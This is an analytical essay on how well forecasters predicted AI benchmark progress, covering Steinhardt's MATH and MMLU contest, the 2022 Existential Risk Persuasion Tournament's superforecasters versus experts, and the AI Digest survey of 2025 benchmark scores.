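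Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The group used Elicit, a tool that did not restrict the distribution. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher.

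This is good evidence that better pay and better software would not have prevented the surprise. It doesn't show exactly how surprised the group should have been in 2022, because Steinhardt reported no forecast from them for that year. Since a record cannot fall, they must have given at most a 25% chance that it would pass 50.3% by 2022, and presumably far less. Samotsvety was Lifland's team, so its forecast and his may not be independent.

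Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* (2022) gives two reasons for the errors. He underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models, and he gave too little weight to how quickly scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise. On SuperGLUE, an earlier set of language tasks, AI systems passed human performance in about a year and a half. The AI researcher Owain Evans gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Evans thought even a score of 80% on MATH should have had more than a 5% chance, but acknowledged that this was hindsight.

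Lifland finished 70th of 146 in the contest's 2022 round despite missing badly on both language benchmarks. The other forecasters had also missed badly, so the ranking did not reveal the error.

Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters. He based this on his own surprise at the 2025 forecast, his impression that he expected faster progress than most colleagues, and a remark to his group that MATH was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do. No researcher had registered a forecast that could test his suspicion.

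### The second round

In July 2022, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group forecasting the best scores on MATH and MMLU for 30 June 2023. They listed considerations, looked up data and made initial forecasts, then discussed and revised them. Steinhardt then published his distributions and the reasoning. He was also the judge of unclear cases on MATH, an arrangement he called "perhaps a bit sketchy".

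For MATH he approached the number from several directions:

- **Possible improvements.** If a large company tried to improve on Minerva, adding up the available methods gave a median gain of 21 points, to about 71%.
- **The trend.** By Steinhardt's count, the record had risen by 2.9 points a month since March 2021, which would lead to 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which again gave 71%.
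- **The chance of no progress.** Language models that set records across many tasks had appeared about 1.7 times a year. If they arrive at random, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For major papers on mathematics in particular he assumed 1.1 a year, which makes the chance of none 33%.

If the two kinds of paper were independent, the chance of having neither would be 6%. Steinhardt doubled this to 12%, because a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other and because the makers of a new model might not test it on MATH. He raised his median forecast from 71% to 73% after seeing the Metaculus community's forecast of 74%.

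For MMLU, Steinhardt noticed that two existing models had different strengths. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but on the science and mathematics subjects it scored 54.9% and Minerva scored 75.0%. Those subjects make up a third of the test, so a single model with both strengths would gain about 6.7 points and score 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for the following year was only 72.5%, and Steinhardt wrote at the time that it seemed too low. His own median was 82%.

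| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 74% | similar to Steinhardt's |
| Last Metaculus median | 76.3% | 86.6% |
| **Result** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself because its forecasts were a little higher, which helped more on MMLU than it hurt on MATH. Hypermind came last. Its MATH forecast was reasonable, but the MMLU result was far outside its distribution for the second year running, even though its forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt and could read his post.

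One commenter suggested that some of Hypermind's forecasts may have been left over from the year before. The best-informed people may also have chosen not to forecast. One participant did not forecast MMLU because they had known GPT-4's score for months before OpenAI published it.

The top of the ranking is based on only two questions, and Steinhardt's MATH forecast was not independent of Metaculus. The comparison uses the Metaculus forecasts from July 2022. Later forecasts were made with more information but were worse on MATH. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* gives a last median of 76.3%, with the middle half of the distribution between 70.7% and 79.5%, and the result fell just below that range. On MMLU, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the result was inside the middle half, between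 85.6% and 87.9%, but GPT-4's score had been public for months by then.

#### Experts and superforecasters

Between Metaculus and Hypermind, Steinhardt placed two groups from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which superforecasters and domain experts forecast AI progress and global risks. He ranked the AI experts above the superforecasters. The tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, so none of its forecasts for these benchmarks had resolved. Steinhardt used the Metaculus forecast of August 2023 as a stand-in for the truth and looked up how likely it made a result above each group's 95th percentile:

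| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |

If the 95th percentiles were well chosen, these figures should typically be near 5%, so both groups' forecasts looked too low, the superforecasters' more so. But the comparison measures distance from another forecast, from Metaculus, the platform Steinhardt ranked first. Metaculus is a sensible stand-in for the outcomes because it had an extra year of information, though its final MATH forecast for 2023 had just turned out too high.

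Part of the gap between the groups arose because not everyone had heard about Minerva. In the tournament's first stage, when the typical forecast dated from July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's existing score. Steinhardt thought the superforecasters might have run out of time, and that the experts might have done better simply because they knew of Minerva's result. By the final stage in October, at least one participant cited the first year of Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. The AI experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%.

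In response to Minerva, Lifland also moved his median date for an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. He was less sure how much one benchmark should affect a forecast of human-level AI, and said he adjusted intuitively for how surprising the result was.

Steinhardt concluded that he had been too pessimistic about experts. He had based his low opinion of them in 2022 on hallway conversations, whereas the later forecasts were formal and numerical, with some financial reward. He acknowledged that experts who choose to register forecasts may also be better forecasters than those who don't.

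### Checking the reasoning

The MATH record of June 2023 came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper in which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4. Steinhardt compared the improvements he had named in advance with his estimate of what each had contributed, in percentage points:

| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A better method than majority vote | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
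| More training on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better chain-of-thought reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance of model size and data | 4, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

The contributions are guesses, because OpenAI had published few details of how it trained GPT-4. They add up to 18 points, compared with an actual rise of 19.3.

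Steinhardt had named most of the right sources, but several of the amounts were wrong. If we take 4 points as his figure for chain-of-thought reasoning, his expectations add up to 23 points, only 5 more than the estimated total. The individual errors add up to 23 points as well. They mostly cancelled out, because he expected too much from majority voting and mathematical training and too little from the rest. (He did not expect every improvement to happen, so his actual forecast was lower than this sum.)

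Some of the apparent successes also matched Steinhardt's forecasts less closely than the table suggests. The gain from chain-of-thought reasoning was within his range, but he had been thinking of better ways to prompt a finished model. In the OpenAI paper, the researchers trained GPT-4 on its own step-by-step solutions that reached the correct answer. They did this to get a consistent format, and Steinhardt inferred from similar work that it had also raised accuracy.

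The zero for majority voting depends on the contest's rules. The paper included a better way to choose among solutions, which added about 10 points, but it did not count because the researchers had trained it on data that the rules excluded. Counting it would have brought the result close to 80%, around the 70th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast instead of the 41st. Either result fits his forecast well, so a good percentile on one question is poor evidence that the forecaster's reasoning was right.

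Steinhardt thought two of his mistakes could recur. He had forgotten that companies usually train larger models on more data, and that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respects. GPT-4 was stronger than Minerva overall, but OpenAI fine-tuned it on only 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

On MMLU, he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models. GPT-4 set the record with five worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. He had also expected better chain-of-thought prompting to help. Better prompting methods existed and would probably have raised the score, but nobody had published an MMLU result that used them.

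Steinhardt's review did not mention a weakness in the arithmetic behind his MMLU forecast. He estimated from the past trend that the record would rise by 10.8 points in a year, and added this to 74.2%, the score of the hypothetical combined model, to get 85%. Adding the same rise to the actual record of 67.5% gives 78.3%. Building a combined model was one way the record could rise over the next year, so he arguably counted some of that progress twice. The higher starting point made his forecast more accurate, because GPT-4 reached 86.4%.

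### The questions for 2024 and 2025

The last two rounds are less well documented. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) concerned the best MATH score by 1 January 2025 and resolved at 94.8%. The record can only rise, so if the same results counted for both that question and the contest, the best score was between 69.6% and 94.8% in June 2024 and at least 94.8% in June 2025.

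| MATH score on 30 June | Hypermind median, August 2021 | Metaculus median, July 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | 83% | 69.6% to 94.8% |
| 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 94.8% |

The Hypermind forecasts from 2021 were therefore at least 38 points too low for 2024 and at least 42 points too low for 2025. The largest gain came first, whereas the forecasters had expected progress to speed up, with the largest gain in the final year. The Metaculus forecasts made just after Minerva were much closer, but the one for 2025 was still at least 6 points too low.

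It is not certain that the same results counted, because people disagreed about allowing calculators. In August 2023, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run computer programs. A commenter who had helped collect the human scores for MATH said that such results did not qualify, since many mathematics contests ban calculators and a short script can solve some problems by trying every possibility. Another commenter pointed out that the text of the Metaculus question did not exclude them.

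The 2023 MMLU record of 86.4% was a lower limit for both later years. Metaculus had forecast 88% for 2024 and 93% for 2025. Human experts would score roughly 90% on the test, so there was little room for a large surprise. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that systems often come close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of release. Once that happens, forecasts miss by fewer points even if the forecasters have not improved. After the MATH score passed 62%, for example, nobody could have underestimated a later score by 38 points.

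## Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 existential risk tournament

Steinhardt ranked the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament above its superforecasters before any of the tournament's benchmark questions had resolved. The first results now confirm his ranking for AI. Across all resolved questions, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

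### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reverses these two numbers, but this must be a mistake, because 88 superforecasters answered one question. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate. The other 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general.

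Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated and revised their forecasts again. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, at the end of a fourth stage.

The tournament had 59 questions, or 172 in a count that presumably treats each date as a separate question. One, listed in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, was about spending on computing power for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, defined the short term as less than three years and the long term as 30 years or more.

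The organisers could reward accuracy on the earlier dates once the outcomes were known. For dates after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the forecasts of other experts and superforecasters and earned more for closer predictions. The organisers also gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, recalled that the organisers wanted each participant to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and to look at more if they could. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

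### The AI outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI outcomes, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer multiple-choice questions about long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
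|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Progress was faster than either group expected on all four. The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise, since even the AI experts had given it less than a one-in-eleven chance. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, less than three years after the tournament closed, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

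The superforecasters also seem to have underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten cited a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

McCluskey's account suggests that the forecasts were low partly because many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, of the kind that had led to disappointment before. McCluskey found this understandable, because anyone who followed AI through the news would have seen 75 years of exaggerated promises, and an industry rarely switches from overstating its progress to understating it. Some teams listed faster-than-predicted progress as a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but others, Hadshar reports, replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past.

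Superforecasters and experts disagreed about benchmarks mostly over the next two years. For 2030, the tournament's original report found little or no difference between the two groups' forecasts of scores on MATH, MMLU or QuALITY. Scores can't exceed 100%, which leaves less room to disagree about a distant date.

### Equal accuracy over 38 questions

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of tournament participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, this is the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The comparison could detect large differences in skill, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

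A group can have a clear lead on AI and still tie overall, partly because only four of the 38 outcomes concern AI. Suppose the AI experts had been one standard deviation better on each of those four, and the groups had tied on the other 34. If every question counts equally, the experts' overall lead would be 4/38, or about 0.11 standard deviations, which is well within the spread that the Forecasting Research Institute found.

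Many of the other questions could hardly separate good forecasters from average ones, because they concerned unlikely events, such as the use of a weapon, that did not happen. If one person gives such an event a 1% chance and another gives it 3%, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009. Both scores are nearly perfect, although one person thought the event three times as likely.

The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on some questions. The overall comparison used each expert's forecasts in their own field, so it included climate experts on climate technology:

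| Result for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups expected far too much progress here, so the low AI forecasts did not come from a general habit of underestimating technology. Forecasts in the Metaculus tournament were similarly too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power.

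The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their lead on AI may therefore partly reflect a tendency among specialists to be optimistic about their own field, which in 2022 would have improved AI forecasts even without special insight into language models. The climate evidence is thin, since it covers only two technologies, both dependent on energy prices and government support.

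### People against simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. The institute attributes this partly to unlikely events not happening and partly to slow-changing quantities, which tend to follow their existing trends.

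The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI questions. A benchmark record cannot fall, so the rule gives the lowest sensible forecast. When people's forecasts are too low, as they were on all three benchmarks, the rule's error is at least as large as theirs. On the Olympiad question, the rule's forecast would have been no gold medal.

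On MATH, the AI experts' median forecast was much more accurate than the no-change rule, which predicts that the record will stay the same. The record was 50.3% when the tournament closed, and the experts' median for 2024 was 80%. The actual score was higher than 80%, but no higher than the 94.8% on which Barnett's question resolved, provided the same results counted for both questions. The experts' median was therefore at most 15 points too low, while the no-change rule was between 30 and 45 points too low. On MMLU, the record rose from 67.5% in 2022 to 86.4% by 2023, so the no-change rule was at least 19 points too low.

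The trend rule would have done better, although its accuracy on MATH depends on which results the line is fitted to. At the rate Steinhardt had calculated, 2.9 points a month, the record would have reached 100% before the end of 2023. A forecast capped at 100% would have been 5 to 20 points too high, not much better than the experts. But nearly all the improvement behind Steinhardt's rate came on a single day, when Minerva was published. A line fitted to the results up to the day before would have been almost flat, and its forecast for 2024 would have been far too low.

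MMLU scores had risen more steadily. Extending them from 67.5% in mid-2022 at Steinhardt's estimate of 10.8 points a year gives 89% in mid-2024, a few points above the 2023 record. The Olympiad had no comparable series of scores to extend. These are rough reconstructions, and the institute may have drawn its trend lines differently, but they suggest that the no-change rule did well overall because of the questions about other subjects.

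### How much the AI comparison can support

The four AI outcomes are far from independent. The 2023 records on MATH and MMLU were both set using GPT-4, and better mathematical reasoning helps on the Olympiad as well as on MATH. Treating the outcomes as independent and multiplying the ratios in the first table would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If one burst of progress caused all four results, they count as little more than a single observation, and the evidence favours the experts by only about 2 or 4 to 1.

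The ratios also depend on how the outcome is defined. Suppose one forecast for a benchmark centres on 70% and another on 80%, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points:

| Outcome | Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 84% | 98% | 1.2 |
| 80% or more | 16% | 50% | 3.2 |
| 90% or more | 2.3% | 16% | 7.0 |

The two forecasts are the same in every row, yet the higher one looks slightly better or seven times better depending on the threshold.

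The experts' 21.4% on MATH is hard to reconcile with another reported figure. *AI forecasting two years in* gives their 95th percentile for 2024 as a score of 95%, which implies little more than a 5% chance of a score of at least 94.8%. The 21.4% may refer to a lower score from earlier in 2024 or to a range of scores. It could also be an average of individual probabilities, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts than a median does. The experts gave more probability than the superforecasters to all four outcomes, so the direction of the difference between the groups is more reliable than its size.

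For the Olympiad question, participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, so the early count has the same bias as Dillon's count of Metaculus date questions. If no system had won gold by mid-2025, the question would still have been open and would not have been among the 38. The three benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they do not have this bias.

The number of AI experts behind these figures is also uncertain. On two of the tournament's other AI questions, Hadshar reports forecasts from only five and nine AI experts, compared with about 30 superforecasters. When five people answer, the median is one person's forecast. On the question that five experts answered, the spread of their forecasts roughly tripled during the tournament, but one or two people changing their minds could have caused this. A small group usually gains less accuracy from taking a median, so the AI experts'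 lead is somewhat more impressive if there were this few of them.

It is also unclear whether technical knowledge produced the experts' lead. McCluskey, who met only a small fraction of the participants, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement follow AI closely and had long taken the possibility of rapid progress seriously. The experts may have done better because they followed the news, as some of them evidently did with Minerva, or because they belonged to a community whose expectations were more accurate.

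*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared other forecasts with 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters had again underestimated it the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. This makes it less likely that the 2022 result was luck.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Superforecasters and experts disagreed much more about the distant future. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts during months of debate.

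The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the experts' better record on benchmarks gives little support to their higher estimate of the risk. Karger and colleagues also found that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, so their short-run forecasts offered little chance to test the views that set them apart.

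The missing correlation does not show that skill in the short run is useless for judging long-run risks. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise shrinks correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that reflects lasting differences between people. If reliability were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 169 participants. Most of the questions were also unrelated to AI, so the test cannot show whether people who forecast AI well held different views on its risks.

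Faster progress in AI would settle only part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the world as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar's companion post on AI risk reports that, among those who responded, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the experts still thought extinction six times as likely.

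In both groups, the people with the highest reciprocal scores, who best predicted others' forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. However, the superforecasters outscored the experts mainly by predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so their high scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than skill at forecasting.

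One of the tournament's questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters' median forecast was 1%, and the median of the five AI experts who answered was 9%.

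## The AI Digest survey of 2025 benchmark scores

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected slow progress in AI. Two years later, AI Digest asked a group that expected fast progress to forecast results on five benchmarks. This group's median forecasts were much closer to the results than most medians in the earlier contests. However, one of the most accurate medians fell between a group of forecasters who guessed too high and another who guessed too low.

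### Who answered

AI Digest ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so respondents were forecasting about a year ahead. They could skip any question, and 421 respondents remained after the organisers filtered the data.

The organisers recruited through Twitter, their mailing list and their own contacts. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) mentions that well-known AI researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford, shared their forecasts publicly, which may have brought in some of their followers. In *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday*, a post on an effective altruism forum, Jonas_ (2025) asked readers to pass the survey on to public intellectuals who write about AI.

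These methods produced an unusual group of respondents. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but 80% of those had five years or less, so only about 15% of all respondents had more. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

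People who expect fast progress will look like good forecasters in any year when progress is fast. A better test of this group is whether they also predicted where progress would be slower.

### The forecasts and the results

The last column of this table shows each error divided by the distance between the starting score and the result. A forecast of no change would appear as −100%, and a perfect forecast as 0%.

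| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Error | Error as a share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | −6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points | +27% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points | −43% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points | −26% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points | −2% |

The typical error was about a fifth of the rise. By the same measure, the Hypermind forecast of the 2022 MATH score had an error of 87%. The comparison somewhat favors the AI Digest respondents, because no result on their benchmarks after the survey closed was as surprising as Minerva's on MATH.

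The forecasts were too low on four benchmarks, but the error was tiny on two of them. The pattern of underestimation was weaker than in the Metaculus tournament.

The shares depend on the starting scores, and two of those are debatable. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024, while the survey was open. The forecast overshot the rise by 38% if measured from 62%, and by 77% if measured from the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3. On Cybench, Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the record was 35%, and learned only later that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. From the correct starting score of 45%, the forecast missed 54% of the rise.

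The revenue forecast was much less accurate than most of the benchmark forecasts. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### Coverage of the 80% intervals

Respondents could also state an 80% interval for each answer. About four in ten of those who answered a benchmark question did.

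| Benchmark | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |

Overall, 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, so the respondents seem to have known how uncertain they were. Even on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low, most of the intervals were wide enough to include the result.

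But five outcomes are too few to establish that the group is well calibrated, however many people forecast them. Coverage on Cybench would have been zero if everyone had given an interval of 50% to 75%, and 100% if everyone had given 60% to 85%. High coverage on one question can mean that people stated sensible intervals or that the result happened to land near the middle of their guesses. The people who stated an interval may also have been more careful than those who did not.

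The OSWorld figure may also be out of date. Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. If Epoch AI calculated coverage from the earlier result, the correct coverage is probably lower, because 72.6% is further from the median.

#### Carlini's survey

Another survey from the same winter found much more overconfidence. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (November 2024), the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for a probability on half of them and, on the other half, for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

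Such ranges can reveal overconfidence before the outcome is known. If half of the respondents say 60 to 80 and the other half say 85 to 95, at most half of them can be right, although calibrated people should be right 90% of the time. Carlini (2025) found this pattern on a question about what percentage of human participants in programming contests the best AI system would beat. At most half of the readers can be right whatever happens by 2027, even though all of them could have answered "0 to 100" and been certain to be right.

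Disagreement like this on a single question is compatible with good calibration, because calibrated people can miss the same question and still be right as often as they expect across many questions. But Carlini saw overconfidence across the whole survey. For example, some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. The ranges for a few questions did seem reasonably wide.

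Some of the ranges that Carlini's readers gave for programming were probably already wrong when they entered them, because they ended below the 50th percentile of human participants, a level that Carlini thought o1 had already reached. AI Digest gave its respondents the current record for every benchmark, which would have prevented most errors of this kind. Its questions also had a one-year horizon, compared with two or more years for Carlini's, and respondents did not have to give an interval. Any of these differences could explain why AI Digest's respondents appeared less overconfident. Luck could also explain it, since the outcomes for Carlini's ranges are not yet known.

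### Why the forecasts missed

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing. For Cybench, Epoch AI found two main reasons for the low forecasts. Many respondents described the tasks as hard without extending the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, because these would suggest that their models were dangerous and attract scrutiny. But Anthropic itself reported the result, for Claude Opus 4.5.

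The outdated starting score must have contributed too. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points from 35%. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%. If respondents instead estimated the share of unsolved tasks that AI would solve, the corrected forecast would be 68%. By this rough calculation, the outdated score explains between 6 and 10 of the 20 points.

Respondents who expected a score near 90% on SWE-benchVerified argued that programming tasks suit reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also said that companies try hard to do well on this benchmark, and that Anthropic often lists it first when it announces a model. Some added that the record was already 72%, and that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they pass the halfway mark.

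Epoch AI thought all of these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that the score had stopped at 80.9%. Mistakes in the benchmark affect only about 5% to 10% of the problems. Together, the models Epoch AI had tested solved 87% of the problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one model solved it. The median forecast of 88% was slightly higher than this combined score.

The starting score of 72% is more likely to have caused the error than Epoch AI's analysis suggests. It was o3's score, which the organisers had rejected. By May 2025, the best score that counted was only 70%, so respondents who started from 72% assumed progress that took more than four months. The *AI 2027* scenario made a similar error. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, it started from 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

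Respondents disagreed about what made OSWorld tasks difficult. Those with high forecasts saw an engineering problem that companies would solve with more effort. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks required a good understanding of images, which language models lacked. Epoch AI considers the second view exaggerated because a system can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, which few people seem to have known at the time.

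### How o3 changed the FrontierMath forecasts

OpenAI announced o3 about a month before the survey closed. The best score on FrontierMath had been 2%, and OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. Binksmith and colleagues told later respondents that the record was 24%, an estimate that allowed for uncertainty about how much o3 had cost to run.

That score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Epoch AI reports that their median was about 30 points below the eventual result of 40.7% and that the median of later respondents was about 10 points above it, which implies medians of about 11% and 51%.

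The survey's overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, but it was not typical of forecasts made either before or after the announcement. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters from before the announcement and 275 from after it. If FrontierMath respondents divided in the same way and nearly all of the earlier ones were below 40%, about three-quarters of the later ones must have been above it. With fewer early respondents, the overall median would have been too high.

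Metaculus users, who answered the survey's questions on their own platform after the o3 announcement, forecast even higher scores than the survey's respondents did. Their joint forecasts were 25 points too high on FrontierMath (65.7%) and slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified (89.3%), and both were less accurate than the survey's medians. On Cybench (70.3%) and OSWorld (70.8%), their forecasts were closer to the results than the survey's medians were. Between 8 and 15 people answered each of these questions, so the forecasts are noisy.

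Epoch AI's analyst made the same mistake on FrontierMath. In May 2025, the analyst expected the score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and thought in hindsight that even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. The 75% figure assumes that a system able to handle graduate mathematics would solve both the undergraduate problems, about a quarter of the benchmark, and the graduate problems, about half. But AI systems do not rank problems by difficulty as people do. They can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument that would not count as a proof, while failing on nominally easier problems. The analyst also put too much weight on a single jump from 2% to about 25%, which came within two months of the benchmark's publication.

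After Minerva in 2022, forecasters faced a similar choice between extrapolating a sudden jump and assuming that progress would slow. Steinhardt assumed slower progress on MATH, and his forecast was close. The later respondents in the AI Digest survey expected the FrontierMath score to rise by about 27 points within a year, but it rose by about 17.

The o3 announcement also made the rankings less fair. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 8th among those who forecast before it but 41st overall. Of the 40 people ahead of him, 33 had forecast after the announcement, compared with the 27 expected if timing made no difference. The advantage was modest, perhaps because the later group overestimated FrontierMath scores. Cotra forecast a week before the announcement and still came third.

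### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to make higher benchmark forecasts but were no more accurate. Their mean score over the five benchmarks was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who gave later dates. Scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time.

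A general tendency toward high or low forecasts made little difference to the total because the misses went in both directions. Higher forecasts would have helped on Cybench and OSWorld, and lower ones on SWE-bench Verified.

The median respondent expected human-level AI in 2030, and the benchmark forecasts were about right. The AI Futures Project wrote that this would "naively" suggest that AI is on course for 2030. But people who expected human-level AI later forecast the benchmarks just as well, so five benchmark scores from one year are not enough to determine which view is correct.

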